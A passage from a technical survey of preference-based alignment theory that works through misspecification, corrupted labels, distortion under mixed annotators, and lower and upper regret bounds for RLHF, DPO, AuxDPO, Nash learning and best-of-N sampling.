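| d | (0, 0) | 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accurate member is within 0.035 of the truth everywhere, so 2ε is 0.07. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood instead matches the small difference between a and b almost exactly, which forces the first weight up to 0.46 and gives c the highest fitted reward. A policy that maximizes this reward has a regret of 0.25.

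### A restricted policy class

Gopalan and colleagues study the reverse situation, where two-stage RLHF has an accurate reward and both approaches share a policy class that is too small. In their three-response example, lopsided comparisons make DPO lower the expected reward, even though π_ref is uniform and so no policy can have a density ratio above 3. Good coverage of every policy is therefore not enough for DPO when its policy class is misspecified.

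To see what RLHF does with the same policies, suppose β is large, so that the policy parameters θ move only slightly from their initial value θ₀. The expected reward then changes linearly with θ and the KL penalty quadratically. The best parameters are

θ = θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · g,

where g is the gradient of the expected true reward at π_ref and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy changes with θ. This is a natural-gradient step. It points in a direction that raises the true reward, unless g is zero and the policy doesn't move.

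In the example, the true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and policies are again proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1). The table gives our calculation for β = 10.

| Method | Implicit rewards | Change in expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, 98% of comparisons on one pair | (0.91, −0.91, 0) | −0.030 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | (−0.43, 0.43, 0) | +0.014 |
| RLHF with the true reward | (−0.50, 0.50, 0) | +0.017 |

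RLHF can tolerate the small policy class because the step depends on the reward only through g. Many reward functions share the same g and so lead to the same policy. In the example, adding (0.5, 0.5, −1) to the last row's implicit rewards gives the true rewards up to a constant without changing g. DPO fits the true reward itself within its class, which is harder than finding the best policy in the class.

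Gopalan and colleagues use this observation in their remedy, AuxDPO. It adds an auxiliary number δ(x,a) to the implicit reward of each response and requires

E_ref[δ(x,a) · ∇log π_ref(a|x)] = 0.

Under this constraint, δ can absorb the part of the reward that has no effect on the best step, so θ no longer has to account for it. For large β and unlimited data, AuxDPO provably reaches the RLHF solution up to a small error. In the example, it finds −0.50 regardless of how often annotators compare each pair. However, the estimate depends on comparisons that involve the best response, which make up only 2% of the lopsided dataset.

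The practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty and has 2n auxiliary numbers, one for each response in the dataset. Gopalan and colleagues note that n is typically much smaller than the number of model parameters. But the constraint contains one equation per parameter, so its only exact solution is usually δ = 0, which is ordinary DPO. Any benefit on real models then depends on the penalty being soft, which the theorem doesn't cover.

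The AuxDPO experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. IPO and DPOP are other variants of DPO. The first row uses general preference data, and the second uses comparisons between right and wrong answers from the exam itself.

| Training data | Base model | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
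| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

With UltraFeedback, DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects. In history, accuracy fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO. A second test, on three models and two benchmarks, measured how often the model favoured the better response. AuxDPO had the largest gain in 11 of 12 settings, and IPO in the other. The differences are large, but the tables include no uncertainty estimates and no results for two-stage RLHF, the method AuxDPO is meant to imitate.

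### Which approach has the smaller floor?

The answer depends on which class is wrong. The table assumes unlimited uncorrupted Bradley–Terry labels and leaves out the cost of the KL penalty.

| Reward class of RLHF | Policy class | Smaller floor |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Too small | RLHF, which finds the best policy in the class |
| Wrong | Contains π_β | DPO, which has no floor |
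| Contains the true reward | Contains π_β | Neither, since both floors are zero |
| Wrong | Too small | No general order |

The first row also requires enough coverage for RLHF to learn the true reward from comparisons. When both classes are wrong, the outcome depends on which responses each class fits badly and which pairs annotators compared. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude in their statistical survey of RLHF that the ranking depends on expressiveness, data and misspecification.

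In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims a more general advantage for RLHF over DPO. According to the thesis, when preference probabilities differ from a Bradley–Terry model by at most γ, DPO has a regret of at least order γ, while RLHF with a large enough reward model has a regret of at most order γ². At γ = 0.1, these bounds would be 0.1 and 0.01, up to constants.

The argument doesn't establish this, because it assumes only that the reward class contains a function within order γ² of the true reward, not that training would find it. Both approaches maximize the same likelihood on the same labels, so if both classes are unrestricted, they learn the same distorted reward. In the thesis's own model of the error, labels behave as if they flipped at rate γ/2. With either approach, a true reward difference of 2 then appears as 1.83 for γ = 0.05 and 1.68 for γ = 0.1,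 so the error is first order in γ. This distortion doesn't have to cause regret, since both fits still rank the better response first.

The thesis gives only a short sketch of a proof, and its simulations don't show a second-order effect either. With the widest reward model, the mean reward of RLHF falls from 0.942 at γ = 0 to 0.886 at γ = 0.1 and 0.841 at γ = 0.2. Doubling γ multiplies the loss by 1.8, whereas a second-order error would roughly quadruple it. RLHF loses less than DPO in these simulations, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

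### Three groups and no common reward

Suppose three equally large groups of annotators rank three responses as follows, and everyone always picks the response they rank higher.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

If three equal groups of annotators rank three responses as a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b, then two thirds of annotators prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. Under Bradley–Terry, a two-thirds majority means a reward difference of 0.69. If a is 0.69 above b and b is 0.69 above c, then a should beat c 80% of the time, but it wins only 33%. No single reward function describes the combined labels, even though each group's ranking is consistent.

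If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, maximum likelihood gives the responses equal rewards and predicts a tie every time. If they never compare a with c, it fits the other two pairs perfectly and ranks a first. If they never compare a with b, it ranks b first. The response a policy learns to give therefore depends on which pair is missing from the data.

### How much average utility is lost?

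Regret needs a definition of the true reward, and with mixed annotators a natural choice is the average of their utilities. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers x to y with probability

σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))).

The number s (β in the paper) measures how reliably a difference in utility determines a user's choice. Each user follows the Bradley–Terry model, but the population as a whole generally doesn't.

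The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the learned policy's average utility, given unlimited data. A distortion of D means the regret can be as large as a fraction 1 − 1/D of the best achievable utility. If there is a KL constraint, the comparison is with the best policy that satisfies it.

Some loss is unavoidable. If each user makes only one comparison, and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

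D(s) = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

Gölz and colleagues suggest s = 4.6, at which a user picks a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time. D(s) is then 2.34, so the loss can reach 57%.

The bound comes from a population in which a minority cares a great deal and the majority cares a little. Suppose 19% of users have utility 1 for response a and 0 for everything else, while the other 81% have utility 0 for a and 0.1 for everything else. At s = 4.6, the minority almost always votes for a, and the majority votes against it only 61% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of responses ties and the labels don't distinguish a from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.19 and that of any other response is 0.08. If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle use the pattern of each user's answers. The lower bound then still applies to methods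 that give little probability to a response that loses to every other one, as both RLHF and Nash learning do.

RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, it chooses the response with the highest average win rate against the responses in the data. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is then at most D(s)² (5.5 at s = 4.6) and at least about s when s is large. The same bounds apply to leaderboards that fit Bradley–Terry to votes from different users, such as Chatbot Arena.

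With a KL constraint, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in s. We can see the mechanism with three responses and s = 4.6:

| Response | Utility for 95% of users | Utility for 5% of users | Average utility | Win rate against c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 5.1% |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

Suppose c makes up 98% of the responses that annotators see, and a and b make up 1% each. Almost every comparison involving a or b is then against c, and b does slightly better than a in those comparisons because of its few enthusiastic supporters. Maximum likelihood therefore ranks b above a, although a beats b 70% of the time when annotators compare them directly. If π_ref splits its probability between a and b and almost never gives c, the KL constraint stops the policy from moving to c, and RLHF moves it to b. The resulting policy has an average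 utility of 0.05, when 0.21 was available.

This construction needs comparisons drawn from a distribution very different from π_ref. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the compared responses come from π_ref itself. They prove that RLHF's distortion is unbounded if the two responses in a pair can be correlated. Their analysis allows every policy, so DPO has the same distortion as RLHF throughout. The loss comes entirely from fitting one reward to many users, and a larger policy class wouldn't reduce it.

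### Looking for a policy that nothing beats

*Nash learning from human feedback* looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other allowed policy. It does this without fitting a reward. In the last example, the policy gives response *a*, and in the three-group example it gives each response a third of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is exactly D(s), with or without a KL constraint, so it matches the unavoidable limit. The proof replaces σ with straight lines. If U is average utility, the rate at which policy π beats policy π′ satisfies

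win rate − 1/2 ≤ s · (U(π)/4 − m·U(π′)), where m = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero for that opponent. Rearranging shows that the highest average utility is at most D(s) = 1/(4m) times the Nash policy's.

The same idea works for a *general preference model*, which allows any preference probability for each pair and doesn't assume utilities at all. Let ℓ(π, π′) be twice the rate at which π beats π′, minus one, so that 0 is a tie. Zhou and colleagues replace regret with the *duality gap*

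max over π of ℓ(π, π̂) − min over π of ℓ(π̂, π).

The gap is at most 2, and it is zero if no policy beats π̂. In the three-group example, the policy that always gives *a* has a gap of 2/3, because *c* beats *a* two thirds of the time.

Offline learning becomes harder under this criterion. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove in their paper on χPO that no algorithm can guarantee a small duality gap from single-policy coverage alone. We constructed a small example that shows why. The reference policy gives a and b half the time each, and they tie. It never gives a third response, c, whose results are one of the following:

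| Case | a against c | b against c | A policy nothing beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a wins 75% | c always wins | always a |
| 2 | c always wins | b wins 75% | always b |

In both cases the data cover an unbeatable policy with C = 2, but the data are the same, so the learner can't tell which policy that is. It does best by giving each of the three responses a third of the time, and its duality gap is still 1/3 in both cases, however many comparisons there are. This couldn't happen under Bradley–Terry, where a tie between a and b means they do equally well against c. With general preferences, the data have to cover the possible challengers as well as the policy itself, much as in games between several agents.

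### Corrupted labels with general preferences

Zhou and colleagues extend Square χPO to general preferences with an iterative version of the algorithm. They say its guarantees are the first in this setting to allow for both corrupted labels and privacy noise, and are analogous to those of an iterative version of χPO for clean labels.

A simpler method shows what corruption costs here. Suppose there is one prompt, and the learner estimates ℓ for pairs of responses by least squares and then computes a policy π̂ that nothing beats under the estimate. If the estimate has a root-mean-square error of h on pairs from π_ref, applying Cauchy–Schwarz to both responses gives

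duality gap ≤ 2 · √(C(π) · C(π̂)) · h,

where π is the policy that does best against π̂. Both coverage coefficients appear because neither response in a comparison between π and π̂ comes from π_ref. On the other hand, there is no factor like κ, since the gap is measured in preference probabilities and the learner never has to convert them to rewards.

If the class contains the true preferences and data is unlimited, the bounded-loss argument for adversarial corruption gives h of order √α. With α = 0.01, both coefficients equal to 10, and constants set to 1, the bound is 2, which is vacuous. Under independent contamination, least squares estimates preference probabilities with error at most 2α, so h is at most 4α and the bound is 0.8 for the same α and coefficients.

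A small duality gap still doesn't guarantee high average utility. In the population where every pair ties, every policy has a gap of zero, although one response is worth more than twice as much as the others. If users do have utilities as Gölz and colleagues assume, the straight-line bound on σ links the two measures. For a policy with duality gap G,

U(π̂) ≥ U(π⋆)/D(s) − G/s.

At s = 4.6, a gap of 0.2 from corrupted labels lowers the guaranteed average utility by at most 0.04. The division by D(s) can remove more than half of the best average utility even if no labels are corrupted.

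## Is the amplification unavoidable?

The example with two predictors shows that maximum likelihood can amplify a small error, but a better algorithm might avoid this. Ruling that out requires a proof that covers every algorithm. Such proofs usually describe two worlds that look the same to the learner but require different policies, so any learner does badly in at least one of them. The amount of regret this forces depends on what the learner may assume.

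| Assumption | Regret that no algorithm can avoid, up to constants | What the learner sees in the original proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error ε on the data | √C·ε | a fitted reward model |
| Pointwise error ε, d linear features, far more responses (k) than data | √(d/log k)·ε | rewards |
| Bellman error ε, several steps, one covered policy | √ε | rewards and transitions |
| An attacker alters a fraction α of the data, H steps | dHα | rewards and transitions |

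### When only the average error is small

Suppose a learner has a reward model r̂ and knows only that its root-mean-square error under π_ref is ε. In their paper on best-of-N sampling, Huang and colleagues prove that every algorithm can then have regret of at least ¼·√C·ε against a comparator with coefficient at most C. This holds for any C between 16 and the largest coefficient of any policy.

A small example of our own shows why. Suppose r̂ is 0.5 for every response to a prompt, and π_ref produces a group of rare responses 1% of the time. The true reward of these rare responses is 1 in one world and 0 in another. All other responses have a true reward of 0.5 in both worlds. The error of r̂ is then ε = √(0.01 · 0.5²) = 0.05 in both worlds. If the learned policy produces a rare response with probability h, its regret is 0.5·(1 − h) in the first world and 0.5·h in the second. For any h, at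 least one of these is 0.25 or more, which is half of √C·ε for C = 100.

Huang and colleagues use a more general construction. They also set r̂ to a constant, but they choose the true reward after seeing which policy the algorithm outputs. The true reward of each response is proportional to

(π⋆(a|x) − π̂(a|x)) / π_ref(a|x),

scaled so that the error of r̂ is exactly ε. The regret is then ε times the root mean square of this ratio under π_ref. If the learned policy has a large coefficient, they take π_ref as the comparator. Otherwise they take a mixture of π_ref and the policy with the largest coefficient. In both cases, the two policies are far enough apart to give the bound.

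In this proof, the true reward can fall outside the range that the rest of the paper assumes. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a million and ε is 0.05, its constructed reward can be about 50. The conclusion doesn't depend on such large rewards, since all rewards in our example lie between 0 and 1. The example also works for other values of C and ε whenever √C·ε is at most 0.5 and some group of responses has probability 1/C.

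A more important limitation is that the learner has only the fitted reward model, not the comparisons used to fit it. In our example, the comparisons would almost always be enough to tell the two worlds apart. The rare responses win 62% of their comparisons with the others in the first world and 38% in the second, and 10,000 comparisons include about 198 such pairs.

Amortila and colleagues note that even a learner that has the data can't avoid amplification under average misspecification if it must output a member of the class, because the class may contain only the concentrated predictor. Their result is for numerical labels, but it holds for any kind of label, since labels can't help a learner with only one option.

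We can extend the bound to every learner with access to comparisons if most prompts are new. Suppose there are far more prompts than comparisons, and an independent coin toss for each prompt decides whether its rare responses are worth 1 or 0. The reward class contains only the function that is 0.5 everywhere, so its average misspecification is still 0.05. Labels on the training prompts give no information about a new prompt, so any policy has an expected reward of 0.5 there. A comparator that gives a rare response exactly when it is worth 1 has an expected reward of 0.75 and a coefficient C of about 50. Every algorithm therefore has a regret of 0.25, or 0.7·√C·ε.

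This example depends on the coin tosses being independent. If the quality of rare responses followed a pattern across prompts, a learner could look for that pattern in the comparisons even if no function in R expressed it.

### An algorithm that reaches the limit

Huang and colleagues match their lower bound with InferenceTimePessimism, the chi-squared method from their experiments with best-of-N. It samples approximately from the penalized policy without training a new model:

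1. Draw N responses from π_ref, score them with r̂, and find the number λ for which the weights max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) average to 1.
2. Draw N more responses. Accept each one with probability equal to its weight divided by (R − λ)/β, the largest weight possible when rewards lie between 0 and R.
3. Return the first accepted response, or one further draw from π_ref if the algorithm accepted none.

With β = ε/√C, the algorithm keeps the earlier regret bound for the chi-squared penalty, up to constants, so it matches the lower bound. The second step needs N of order (R/β)·log(R/(βε)) samples to accept one. For R = 1, C = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is about 1,700 samples per prompt, with constants set to 1. Drawing more samples can't push the regret above the bound, whereas best-of-N eventually gets worse.

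The sample requirement is also close to unavoidable. Huang and colleagues construct problems, with C bounded up to logarithmic factors, in which any algorithm that draws N responses, for N below about 1/ε, has regret of order 1/N up to logarithmic factors. An algorithm therefore needs at least order 1/ε responses to match the lower bound on regret.

In our example with a constant r̂, the chi-squared policy is π_ref. Its regret is 0.495 if the rare responses are good and 0.005 if they are bad. A policy that chooses rare or common responses with equal probability has a regret of 0.25 in both cases, so the algorithm is optimal only up to a constant factor.

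Block, who worked on that paper, has since argued in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) that it measures the wrong things. Multiplying r̂ by a positive constant changes its squared error but not which response best-of-N picks. Sriraman and Block therefore measure how often r̂ and the true reward disagree about which of two responses from π_ref is better. A tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half a disagreement. They also replace expected reward with the *win rate*, the probability that a response from the policy has a higher true reward than one from π_ref, with a tie counting as half a win.

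With these measures, best-of-N is optimal if N is well chosen, and the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than their new variant of best-of-N. They conclude that the earlier negative result for best-of-N came from the assumptions of the analysis. Their guarantee doesn't extend to expected reward. They show that a small disagreement rate can't ensure low regret in expected reward, because a disagreement counts the same whether the two rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10.

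The new measures change which algorithm is best but don't remove amplification. In our two worlds, r̂ scores every pair as a tie, so its pairwise error is half the share of pairs with one rare response, or 0.99%. Yet every policy falls at least 25 percentage points short of the best win rate in at least one of the two worlds.

### Small errors everywhere, with linear features

A pointwise bound rules out this example because its error reaches 0.5 on the rare responses. Under such a bound, the class contains a reward function that leads to a good policy, and the difficulty is finding it. Amortila and colleagues cite lower bounds by Du and colleagues, by Van Roy and Dong, and by Lattimore and colleagues (*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, 2019), which show that amplification is unavoidable when coverage is measured relative to the function class.

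The reason is geometric, and we can derive it for comparisons directly. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but a huge number can be nearly perpendicular. Give each of k responses a random feature vector whose coordinates are all +1/√d or −1/√d. By Hoeffding's inequality, some such choice makes the inner product of every two different vectors at most

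2·√(log k / d)

in absolute value. With d = 1,000 and k = 1 million, that is 0.235.

Now suppose one hidden response a⋆ has reward Δ and all others have reward 0. The linear function Δ·⟨φ(a⋆), φ(a)⟩ is exact on the hidden response and off by at most 0.235·Δ on the rest. The class of linear rewards therefore has a pointwise error ε of at most 0.235·Δ, which makes Δ at least 4.25·ε. In general, the hidden reward can be as large as

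ε · √d / (2·√(log k)).

Comparisons between ordinary responses are fair coin tosses, so only a comparison that includes the hidden response helps to find it. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains at most 20,000 responses, or 2% of the million. If the hidden response is equally likely to be any of them, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least about 4.2·ε. Optimizing one of the linear rewards in the class would select the hidden response, but the data don't identify that reward.

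The factor of √d can't get much worse if the learner may choose which responses to label. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, there is a way to spread labels over the responses that gives φ(a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(a) ≤ d for every response a, where Σ is the second-moment matrix of the labelled features. Errors of size ε in numerical labels then shift the least-squares prediction for a by at most

ε · E|φ(a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ| ≤ ε · √(φ(a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(a)) ≤ ε·√d.

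Even with unlimited labels, this argument only guarantees regret of at most 2ε·(1 + √d), or about 65·ε for d = 1,000. The upper bound transfers less directly to comparisons than the lower bound does, because the learner has to cover feature differences and logistic regression again introduces a factor that depends on κ. In the offline setting, the learner also can't choose the data, so √(φ(a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(a)) can be far larger than √d.

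With enough data, the lower bound disappears. The construction can hide a response that is better by m·ε only among at most about exp(d/(4m²)) responses. For d = 1,000, this limit is about 6 million responses for m = 4 and 10²⁷ for m = 2. A learner who can examine them all finds the hidden response without using the features. If the set of responses is fixed and finite and the data cover all of it, exponentially many labels would therefore remove the amplification, so it is not strictly an error floor. Collecting that many labels is impractical when there are 10²⁷ responses.

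Amortila and colleagues avoid amplification by assuming bounded density ratios. This doesn't contradict the lower bound. If π_ref is uniform over a million responses, the hidden response has a density ratio of a million, even though the features vary in every direction. The statistical part of their bound grows with that ratio, so the guarantee is useful only with many more than a million examples.

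### Several steps and one covered policy

In sequential problems, misspecification can also hurt because the learner may be unable to fit the targets used in value iteration. This standard method works backwards from the last step. At each step, the target for an action's value is the immediate reward plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. The *inherent Bellman error* is the largest distance between such a target and the nearest function the learner can fit, over all the value functions it might use for the next step.

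If the data cover every state, value iteration has a regret linear in this error. The case where the data cover only the comparator is the subject of Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For linear value functions, they give an algorithm whose regret is at most of order

C · poly(d, H) · (√ε + 1/√n),

where ε is now the inherent Bellman error and C is a coverage coefficient based on features. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root, even with two features, two steps, four actions and a bounded C. Relative to ε, the regret grows by a factor of 1/√ε, which is 10 when ε = 0.01 and 100 when ε = 0.0001.

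Their proof starts with a simpler example in which only the second step gives a reward. The reward is the second feature plus or minus the first, and the learner can't tell the sign from the data, because the first feature is zero for every response in them. The first step leads to one of two states, x or x′, and the learner doesn't know which. With ε = 0.01, the rewards are as follows.

| State | Action | Features | Reward if the sign is plus | Reward if the sign is minus |
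|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | (1, 0.995) | 1.995 | −0.005 |
| x | 1 | (−1, 1.005) | 0.005 | 2.005 |
| x′ | 0 | (1, 1.005) | 2.005 | 0.005 |
| x′ | 1 | (−1, 0.995) | −0.005 | 1.995 |

The comparator chooses between the two actions uniformly at random. Its expected features are (0, 1), which the data cover, and its expected reward is 1. A learner that maximizes the known second feature picks action 1 in state x and gains 0.005 in that feature. If the sign is plus, its reward is 0.005 and its regret is 0.995. A difference of 0.01 between the features of the two states is enough to reverse the choice of action.

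Tossing a coin would solve this example, so the full construction adds states where coin tosses do worse. In these states, the second feature is 1 + ℓε for one action and 1 − ℓε for the other, with ℓ up to 1/√ε. With ε = 0.01, these values reach 1.1 and 0.9, and a coin toss loses 0.1, or √ε, in the known feature. The learner has to randomize less as ℓ grows, and Golowich and Moitra show that no way of doing so brings the loss below order √ε in every problem of this family.

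The comparator in the paper's proof isn't the optimal policy, and the paper leaves open whether regret against an optimal comparator could be linear in ε. It also notes that learners who collect new data during training can achieve a linear rate, so the square-root dependence on ε comes from working offline.

The learner in this theorem observes rewards. Replacing exact rewards with comparisons can't make the problem easier, because a learner who sees the rewards could generate Bradley–Terry labels from them. But the dataset consists of separate steps, whereas annotators usually compare whole trajectories, and preference-based guarantees assume that the data cover those trajectories. Extending the bound to that setting would need a new construction with trajectory coverage. The bound does not apply to language models in the one-step formulation, which has no next state and hence no Bellman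 target to misfit.

### An attacker who concentrates on rare responses

Corrupted data can force regret even if the class contains the true reward and the data cover everything. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker who may alter a fraction α of the data can force regret of order dHα in linear Markov decision processes. This remains true if the attacker changes only rewards, and even if the learner chose how to distribute the data.

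The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. If there are d combinations of state and action, each with its own feature, at least one makes up no more than 1/d of the data. An attacker who uses the whole budget on that combination can shift its average reward by dα. The combination then looks better than a rival by dα/2, but it could truly be either better or worse by that amount. With d = 100, α = 0.001 and one step, the shift is 0.1 and the regret is at least 0.05 in one of the two cases. If d is 1/α or more, the attacker can corrupt all the data on some combination.

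Zhang and colleagues contrast this with estimating a single mean from corrupted data, where the error needn't grow with the dimension. Here the learner must estimate d separate averages, and the attacker can corrupt whichever has the least data. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) adapts the construction to show that a corruption term of order dζ/n is optimal for linear problems, where ζ is the total corruption and ζ/n corresponds to α.

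We can't simply generate comparisons from the rewards in this proof, because the rewards are noisy and the resulting labels generally wouldn't follow Bradley–Terry in the mean rewards. Each comparison would also use two observations that an attacker might have altered. But the idea still applies to comparisons, as our example below shows.

Suppose π_ref gives a rare response with probability p = 0.01 and common responses otherwise. Both responses in a comparison come from π_ref, so 2p(1 − p) = 1.98% of comparisons, or about 2p, pair the rare response with a common one. With n = 10,000, only about 198 comparisons provide information about how the rare response ranks. With α = 0.02, the attacker may alter 200 labels, which is enough to decide practically all of these comparisons.

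| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the rare response | 1 | 0 |
| Reward of the common responses | 0 | 1 |
| Honest win rate of the rare response | 73% | 27% |
| Win rate after the attack | 50% | 50% |
| Average number of labels altered | 46 | 46 |

The attacker reverses just enough randomly chosen labels to make the rare response tie. Both worlds then produce the same distribution of datasets, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help. A policy that gives the rare response with probability h has a regret of 1 − h in World 1 and h in World 2, so its regret is at least 0.5 in one of them.

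The attack uses less than a quarter of the budget here. Creating a tie never requires reversing more than about half the labels on the rare response, so a budget of α = p is enough for any reward gap. Smaller budgets hide smaller differences. With α = 0.001, the attacker can shift the win rate by about 5 percentage points, which hides a reward difference of 0.2 in either direction and forces a regret of 0.1, equal to Cα because C = 100 for a policy that always gives the rare response.

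The same calculation gives the factor d for preference data. Suppose there are d responses, each with its own reward parameter. Each comparison involves two responses, so however the learner chooses the pairs, at least one response appears in at most 2/d of the comparisons. If the other responses are all equally good, the attacker can hide whether this one is better or worse. For dα below 1 and large n, the regret is at least about dα, which is 0.1 for d = 10 and α = 0.01.

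Independent contamination can't be concentrated on chosen comparisons, so the same α of 0.02 could lower the rare response's win rate in World 1 only from 73.1% to 71.6%.

Contamination can still force a large regret if annotators make only lopsided comparisons. Suppose they compare responses a and b only with a poor response c, which has reward 0. One of a and b has reward 5 and the other 4, so without contamination they beat c 99.3% and 98.2% of the time. If 1.1% of labels are contaminated, and the contaminated labels in comparisons with the better response always favour c, both responses appear to win 98.2% of the time. The data then look the same whether a or b is better, so the learner's regret is at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. With rewards of 10 and 9, contaminating 0.008% of labels is enough. The exponential factor κ in the upper bounds therefore can't be removed in general,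 although direct comparisons between a and b would make this attack much harder.

Without uniform coverage, these lower bounds don't determine the exponent of α. The known upper bounds grow at best like √α, but our example gives a lower bound of only Cα. Zhang and colleagues list closing a similar gap for observed rewards as an open problem. Under uniform coverage, the upper bound of Mandal and colleagues and the lower bound are both nearly linear in α.

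Zhang and colleagues also prove that a learner without full coverage can't adapt to an unknown α. If its regret goes to zero on every clean dataset that covers the comparator, then some corrupted dataset makes its regret at least 0.5 with probability at least 1/4. The table above shows why this should hold for comparisons too. In World 2, an attacker could reverse about 92 labels so that the rare response wins 73% of the time, as it does in World 1 without an attack. A learner that does well on clean data has to treat these labels as clean and choose the rare response, which gives a regret of 1 in World 2. With full coverage, Zhang and colleagues have an algorithm that doesn't need α as an input, provided its regression method doesn't need it either.

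### A claimed bound for biased feedback

One further lower bound concerns preference data from the start. In an unreviewed working paper, Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers a learner who can choose which of n prompts to ask about. On a share s of prompts, the feedback is biased by an amount b. The claimed minimum regret is

(γ/4) · exp(−n·s·k(b)), where k(b) = 4b·atanh(2b),

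and γ is the loss from following the wrong world's optimal policy.

This expression goes to zero as n grows, so it isn't an error floor. With s = 0.05 and b = 0.1, it is 0.0043·γ at 1,000 queries and practically zero at 10,000. Gaikwad also claims that a learner who can recognize the biased prompts needs only about log(γ/η)/(2sb²) queries to reduce the regret to η.

The definitions don't support that second claim. Consider biased prompts with two responses, A and B. In one world, A is better and annotators favour the better response with probability 1/2 + b. In the other, B is better and annotators favour the better response with probability 1/2 − b. Annotators therefore favour A with probability 1/2 + b in both worlds, or 60% of the time if b = 0.1, so the labels have the same distribution. Knowing which prompts are biased doesn't help, because a majority vote gives the same answer in both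 worlds.

The lower bound remains valid under these definitions but is much too weak. The labels contain no information about which world is true, so if the two worlds mirror each other, every algorithm has regret at least γ/2 in one of them, for any n. If annotators instead favour the truly better response in both worlds, the formula and the majority vote both make sense, but the feedback is then only noisy, and enough labels overcome the noise.

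## Can any algorithm keep the error from being amplified?

An algorithm can avoid amplification if some member of the class is accurate on every response and no policy produces any response far more often than it appears in the data. Amortila and colleagues prove this for *disagreement-based regression*, whose error floor doesn't depend on C. Their theorem is about numerical labels, but the argument carries over to comparisons with few changes. Nobody knows how to run the algorithm efficiently.

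### Comparing predictors only where they disagree

In the example with two predictors, least squares picks the harmful one because many small gains on common inputs outweigh its large error on the rare ones. Disagreement-based regression discards the points where such small gains accumulate. It compares two candidates f and g only on data points where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ, and it outputs the f that minimizes

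max over g of (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[|f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ] · [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²],

where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score of f is thus the largest amount by which its loss exceeds a rival's on the points where the two disagree. Subtracting the rival's loss matters because every pair of candidates has its own set of points, and labels may be noisier in some sets than in others.

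With ε = 0.05, C = 100 and τ = 3ε = 0.15, the two predictors differ by only 0.05 on the common inputs. This is below τ, so the algorithm ignores those inputs. On the rare inputs the predictors differ by 0.44, and the squared error is 0.24 for the concentrated predictor and 0.0025 for the spread one. With unlimited data, the concentrated predictor scores 0.0024 and the spread predictor scores 0, so the algorithm picks the spread predictor.

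### The proof in three steps

Let f⋆ be the true function and f̄ a member of the class within ε of it everywhere.

The first step shows that f̄ can't lose, on average over the labels, at any point that counts. If f differs from f̄ by at least τ, then f is off by at least τ − ε, while f̄ is off by at most ε. The squared error of f is therefore larger by at least

(τ − ε)² − ε² = τ² − 2τε,

which is never negative if τ ≥ 2ε. A candidate with a large error in one place can't compensate by being slightly better elsewhere.

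The second step controls sampling noise. If τ ≥ 3ε, the variance of the loss difference between f and f̄ is at most 12 times its mean, so the noise is small whenever the difference is. Bernstein's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true difference is at most twice the measured one plus

s = (80/3) · log(|R|/δ)/n,

for every f in the class R at once. The same inequality, with the roles of f and f̄ exchanged, shows that the measured score of f̄ is at most s/2.

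In the third step, the output f̂ has the lowest measured score, so its score is also at most s/2. Its true loss difference from f̄ is then at most 2·(s/2) + s = 2s.

To turn this into a bound on the error, consider the points where f̂ is off by 4ε or more. There f̂ and f̄ differ by at least 3ε, so these points count, and their squared error in excess of ε² contributes at most 2s to the average over the data. Under another distribution it contributes at most C times as much, where C is now the largest density ratio. All other points have a squared error below 16ε². Up to a small change inside the logarithm, the mean squared error under the new distribution is therefore at most

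17ε² + C · (160/3) · log(|R|/δ)/n.

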